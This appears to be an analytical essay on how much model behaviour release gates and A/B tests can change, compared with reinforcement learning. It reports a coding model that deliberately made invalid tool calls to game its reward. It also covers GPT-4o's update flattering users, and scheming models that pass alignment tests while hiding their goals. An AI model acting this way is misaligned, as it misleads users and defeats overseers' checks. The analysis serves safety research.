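A release gate based on user retention looks a lot like reinforcement learning. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a response that earns a reward of 1 changes the weights, and a response that earns 0 leaves them unchanged. Similarly, when a developer A/B tests a whole update, they keep the new weights if more users return and the old ones otherwise.

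The two processes have the same form, but they differ greatly in the number of steps and in how much feedback each step uses. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rewards each, so each step could receive up to 512 bits. A developer with 24 gates a year would need 21 years to apply that many. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 92 changes in October 2025. If every change had gone through its own A/B test, a year at that rate would apply at most 1,100 bits, about as many as two of R1-Zero's steps could receive.

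The analogy is much stronger when a company trains on its users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the result on a set of tests. It can deploy a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, the final check would apply at most about 1,750 bits a year. Cursor doesn't publish the number of rewards, but even 1,000 pass-or-fail rewards per cycle would supply up to 1.75 million bits a year.

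With that much feedback, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, such as a failed attempt to read a file or run a command. A release gate could have selected for this trick only if one of the variants already used it.

Training on users' reactions can also change a product noticeably. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy each version of its autocomplete model and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

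### More bits don't mean proportionally more improvement

A training run may receive 67,000 times as many bits as a leaderboard choice without improving the model 67,000 times as much. The experiments with tiny adapters showed that about 200 bits can be enough for most of the gain on maths problems. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. With 512 rewards per step, ten steps would provide about 5,000 bits, or 0.1% of R1-Zero's ceiling.

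Even in theory, the gain grows much more slowly than the number of bits. Mroueh's limit on the gain is proportional to the square root of the shift, so 67,000 times as many bits would allow about 260 times the gain.

The most direct comparison comes from Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*. They made 5,000 variants of a model by adding small random numbers to its weights, scored each variant on 200 problems and kept the best. They also trained the same model with reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies, a method that works in rounds. Each round makes new random variants and moves the weights toward those that scored well. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The scores for the single best variant are those given by Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*

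| Method | Ceiling | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 58.8% | 43.2% |
| Best of 5,000 variants | 12.3 bits | 67.9% | 48.5% |
| Evolution strategies, 167 rounds of 30 variants | 38,000 bits | 71.7% | 54.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 205,000 or 1.6 million bits | 72.1% | 54.1% |

(The ceiling for reinforcement learning depends on whether the published batch size of 1,024 counts responses or problems. The lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that all methods used equal computing power. The ceiling for evolution strategies assumes that each round can use every variant's full score, which is one of 201 possible values.)

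Choosing one of 5,000 variants gave 68% of reinforcement learning's gain on GSM8K and 49% on MATH-500, with less than a ten-thousandth of the bits. It took no less work, though, because scoring the variants required a million graded answers.

There is good reason not to expect this from a leaderboard, because much of the gain came from format. Gan and Isola found that when the best 50 variants of a larger model voted, 19.0% of the test questions became correct only because the answer now appeared in the place the grading program checks, while 12.3% were real corrections. Reinforcement learning also gained a lot from format. Learning to put the answer in the right place probably takes very few bits, and a developer's finished variants would presumably all do it already.

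The result is also fragile. Cendra and colleagues repeated the method with 1,000 variants. On GSM8K, the chosen model scored 66.1%, compared with 61.5% for the starting model. On MATH-500, the chosen model beat the starting model by 5 percentage points on the problems used for choosing but scored 1 point lower on the test.

### One choice or one choice per prompt

Papers on language models usually report KL divergence for responses, which is easy to confuse with the bits in a choice of variant. *Retaining by Doing* reports a divergence of 2.6 for Llama after reinforcement learning on instruction following, which is 3.8 bits if the unit is nats. Choosing the best of 27 variants gives a shift of 3.4 bits. These similar figures don't mean that the training and the choice were about equally strong, because the first is for responses and the second is for variants.

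Suppose a program writes 27 responses to every prompt and keeps the best one. Beirami and colleagues define the divergence separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so it is at most 3.4 bits however many prompts the program answers. But the program makes a new choice for each prompt, so over 1,000 prompts its choices can shift the responses by up to 3,400 bits in total.

A developer who picks the best of 27 variants chooses once, and that variant then generates all 1,000 responses. By the data processing inequality, the choice can shift the whole set of responses by at most 3.4 bits from what a randomly chosen variant would have generated, or an average of 0.0034 bits per response.

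Choosing separately for each prompt is more powerful because the program can keep the funniest answer to one prompt and the most accurate answer to another, even if no single variant would have written both. The work must also be repeated for each prompt, whereas a developer tests variants only once.

Users could still notice a difference from the previous model despite the average of 0.0034 bits. The limit of 3.4 bits applies only to comparisons with the source distribution. Two individual variants can differ by many bits per prompt, as in the earlier example of a setting that makes a model answer in French.

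### What would narrow the gap

Automatic scoring would narrow the gap mainly by making rounds faster. Since Arena's AutoEval needs no votes on the new model, a developer could use it to run a round every day. With 27 variants per round and full inheritance, a year of daily rounds would apply up to 1,700 bits, and the small training run would receive only about 180 times as many. With hourly rounds, it would receive about 8 times as many.

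At that pace, selection would hardly differ from training. Evolution strategies already work this way, and in Gan and Isola's experiment they performed about as well as reinforcement learning. They did clearly better than choosing once from a single pool, although both methods tested about 5,000 variants. Part of the advantage came from using all the scores in each round instead of only the winner's.

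Faster scoring helps only while higher scores reflect better variants rather than luck. Cendra and colleagues ranked 200 variants by their accuracy on the 200 problems used to choose among them. Up to about 80%, variants that did better on those problems also did better on new ones. From there to the top score of 88%, accuracy on new problems stayed at about 68%, so the last 8 points were luck. Scoring on 1,000 problems instead of 200 raised the final accuracy of the best of nine runs from 71.0% to 73.5%.

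When variants differ widely, the maximum number of bits stays the same, but less of the selection is lost to noise and each bit changes the model more. Such variants may become easier to find as models grow. Among Gan and Isola's random variants, the share that at least matched the original model on GSM8K rose from 0% for a model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for one with 32 billion. Most of the variants were specialists, however, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. A leaderboard that mixes many kinds of prompts would average out much of those differences.

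Large differences between variants also make the result of a search less predictable. Cendra and colleagues ran ten searches for a variant good at number puzzles, using a method that predicts which variants are worth testing. The winners averaged 20% on the test, but one scored 34%, and later searches never found another that good.

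## What a few bits can and cannot change in a model's behaviour

A few bits of selection can make a common habit nearly universal in released models, but a habit that training rarely produces will usually stay rare. The effect of selection therefore depends mainly on how common the habit already is among the variants being compared.

### Rare traits

By Mroueh's bound, choosing the best of N variants makes any trait at most N times as likely to reach users, so a quirk found in one variant in 1,000 has at most a 2.7% chance of reaching them when N is 27. The chance gets that high only if a variant with the quirk always beats those without it, and few traits are that popular. The last column below is for a trait that adds one standard deviation to a variant's measured score, or about 12 Arena points in the earlier example with 3,000 votes per variant and a true spread of 10 points.

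| Share of variants with the trait | Chance of release, if the trait always wins | Chance of release, if it adds 12 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 100% | 89% |
| 10% | 94% | 39% |
| 1% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Jessica Taylor proved an early form of this rule for software agents. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes her "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the top 10% of its options instead of taking the best one. On average, its choices do at most ten times as much harm as ordinary ones, even if the ranking ignores harm. Similarly, a release gate that passes one variant in ten can raise the expected harm from a hidden flaw at most tenfold.

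The rule also limits how far a flawed metric can mislead a developer, as Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They study responses, but the proof works for variants too. Suppose the metric disagrees with the developer's real preferences on a share ε of random pairs of variants. The winner's true win rate against a random variant is at most N × ε lower than its win rate under the metric.

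If ε is 1%, the best of five variants wins 83% of comparisons according to the metric and truly wins at least 78%. For the best of 27, the figures are 96% and at least 69%. With 100 variants, the formula guarantees nothing, because the winner could have been selected entirely through the metric's errors. Sriraman and Block conclude that best-of-N works very well when N is tuned, since good candidates are missed when N is small and the metric's errors are exploited when it is large.

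### Traits that come in degrees

Most habits, such as flattery or wordiness, are a matter of degree. If the trait and the scores are normally distributed, and the noise in the scores has nothing to do with the trait, choosing the best of N changes the trait on average by

c × √reliability × E_N standard deviations

E_N is still the expected maximum, but c is now the trait's correlation with true quality on the metric instead of with measured scores. Plant and animal breeders use the same formula when they select on one trait to change another. *Statistical methods for the quantitative genetic analysis of high-throughput phenotyping data* (2019) uses heritability in place of reliability. Breeders sometimes gain more by selecting on the indirect trait if they can select on it more strongly or quickly, and the same is true of proxy metrics in A/B tests.

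With a correlation of 0.3, a reliability of 0.7 and 27 variants, the change is 0.3 × 0.84 × 2.00, or half a standard deviation. Without selection, 2.3% of variants are more than two standard deviations above the average for the trait. With selection, the released variant is that extreme about 6% of the time. The table uses a reliability of 0.7 throughout.

| Correlation with quality | Best of 5: average change | Best of 5: chance of an extreme variant | Best of 27: average change | Best of 27: chance of an extreme variant |
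| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.8% | 0.17 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 4.1% | 0.50 | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 6.3% | 1.00 | 13% |

Shifting a trait by half a standard deviation takes only about 0.2 bits of selection on that trait. Whether users would notice the shift depends on how much the variants differ. Suppose the average variant agrees with 40% of users' false claims. This much selection raises the rate to 41% if the standard deviation between variants is 2 percentage points, and to 45% if it is 10 points.

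### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of selection for an unwanted trait is the update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Later that year, the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

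According to the Times, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Experienced staff at OpenAI also chat with each candidate, which the company calls a vibe check. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April.

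The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

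Users began complaining right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring GG, the version from late March.

### How many bits the choice of HH was worth

If "a handful" means five, choosing HH from the finalists applied at most 2.3 bits of selection, or 2.6 if keeping GG counts as a sixth option. The number of versions before the shortlist isn't public. If there were 30, the whole process applied at most 4.9 bits, of which up to 2.6 came from the intelligence and safety scores that decided the shortlist.

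Noise probably removed less of this selection than it would at most companies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A test with 1% of them could have given each of five finalists a million users, which was enough for about 0.7 bits of selection on the return rate in the earlier A/B test example.

Only part of that selection would favour flattery. With a correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.7, the best of five would be 0.58 standard deviations more sycophantic than a typical finalist, a shift that takes about 0.25 bits of selection. Even if users cared only about flattery and the test was perfect, the average difference would be 1.2 standard deviations. The choice of HH could therefore explain a large jump in sycophancy only if the finalists differed widely in how sycophantic they were.

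### What training did

Training probably caused most of the sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The Times reports a similar finding from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

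GPT-4o was already learning from users' preferences. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained on their choices. A million such choices can carry up to a million bits, more than 400,000 times the maximum from choosing one of five finalists. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

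GG is further evidence that the flattery came from training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Flattery was therefore probably common among versions of GPT-4o before the contest that HH won.

Properly separating the two effects requires knowing how a randomly chosen finalist would have behaved. If all five finalists had trained with the thumbs-up reward, a random one would probably have flattered users nearly as much as HH, so the choice added little. If only HH had trained with it, the choice was decisive, and all 2.3 bits went to selecting the model that flattered users. Neither account describes how the other finalists were trained.

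In either case, the A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well. An A/B test could catch Meta's V12 because that model had exploited errors in a reward model that real users didn't share. HH exploited the users' own taste, which both training and testing rewarded.

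The testers' doubts were independent of that taste, and OpenAI could have acted on them with only one more bit of selection, the choice of whether to release HH. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

Restoring GG did not remove the flattery. The Times reports that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The flattery stayed because it came with those gains, which biologists call hitchhiking. It may have had serious consequences. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though this count can't show how many of them a less flattering model would have prevented.

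Users' preference for warmth also affected later releases. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A weak preference repeated at every release can add up if each model inherits the result.

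### Scheming: how common it is among variants

Scheming is harder to select against than flattery, because a schemer tries to look like a good model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

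The argument behind this estimate is based on counting the goals that would lead a model to do well in training. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that just wants the coins has one specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness. The schemer would still collect the coins, because doing well in training helps it gain power later. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

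Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose the Mexican one. Training could likewise favour non-schemers as a class, for example because schemers do extra reasoning. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously but don't establish how likely it is. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reply to Carlsmith, rejects the counting argument altogether.

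Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome such a count. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to reach a non-schemer. A very large run may have more than a million steps.

Choosing among finished variants couldn't do the same. Supplying 100 bits would take 22 rounds of 27 variants each, even without noise. The rounds would fail in practice, because the chance that a batch of 27 contained even one non-schemer would be about 2 in 10^29. Training can produce a new kind of model, but a developer can choose only among the models that training has produced. So if training almost never produces schemers, votes and A/B tests won't create them.

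### Scheming: what testing does to a mixed batch

A few bits matter more when some variants scheme and others don't. Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* builds on, is a way to think about this case. It predicts a model's motivations by asking which ones cause behaviour that keeps them in the model. If training reward were all that mattered, three kinds of motivation would do best:

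- wanting reward itself, or something closely tied to it
- wanting some later outcome that the model can pursue only if it is deployed, which is scheming
- a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn high rewards

Developers also test their models, adjust the training and try again, which Mallen calls developer iteration. This works against many misaligned motivations, because behaviour that earns reward in training can fail a later test. For example, a developer can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and is exposed, whereas a competent schemer refuses because its goal is to be deployed. Iteration can therefore remove reward-seekers while leaving the schemers that hide best.

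The rule for rare traits limits how much this can help schemers. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a case where 10% of variants are aligned, meaning they have the motivations their developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned variants and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every variant that fails, the released model is aligned 50% of the time.

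Suppose that 1% of all variants are schemers that pass as often as aligned variants do. The table shows the results for that batch and for one where most variants are aligned.

| | Pass rate | Mostly misaligned batch: before | After | Mostly aligned batch: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 90% | 10% | 48% | 89% | 98% |
| Openly misaligned | 10% | 89% | 47% | 10% | 1% |
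| Schemers | 90% | 1% | 4.8% | 1% | 1.1% |

In the mostly misaligned batch, aligned variants and schemers pass the test equally often, so it makes each 4.8 times as common and leaves ten aligned variants for every schemer. In the mostly aligned batch, 82% of variants pass, so the test can't make any trait more than 1.2 times as common. Testing therefore strongly favours schemers only when most variants fail, which is also when it helps most in finding aligned ones.

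Real schemers might do worse than this because, as Mallen notes, they may misjudge whether they are in a test and could get caught. They might also do better over time, because developers who keep changing the training until their models pass may end up teaching the models to recognise tests. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The same post argues that developers should use such a test only to choose between models, not to train them. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change, and the released model will be aligned about 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Discarding models that fail raises the chance to 50% because it doesn't teach any model to pass. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the distinction between training and testing signals is less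 clear. Ordinary training objectives already include many things that correlate with alignment, and developers have to decide which to train on and which to hold back.

Even when a weak test is used only to choose among variants, it helps little if few of them are aligned. If 1% of variants are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, the released model has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

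These calculations also assume that each variant has its own independent chance of being aligned. A commenter on the original post expected the chances to be correlated, because alignment may turn out to be easy, so that many methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. If each of 27 variants independently had Carlsmith's 25% chance of being a schemer, a perfect test would almost certainly find one that wasn't. But variants usually share most of their training. If that training makes either all of them schemers or none, the perfect test would reject the entire batch a quarter of the time, and the developer would have to change how it trains its models.
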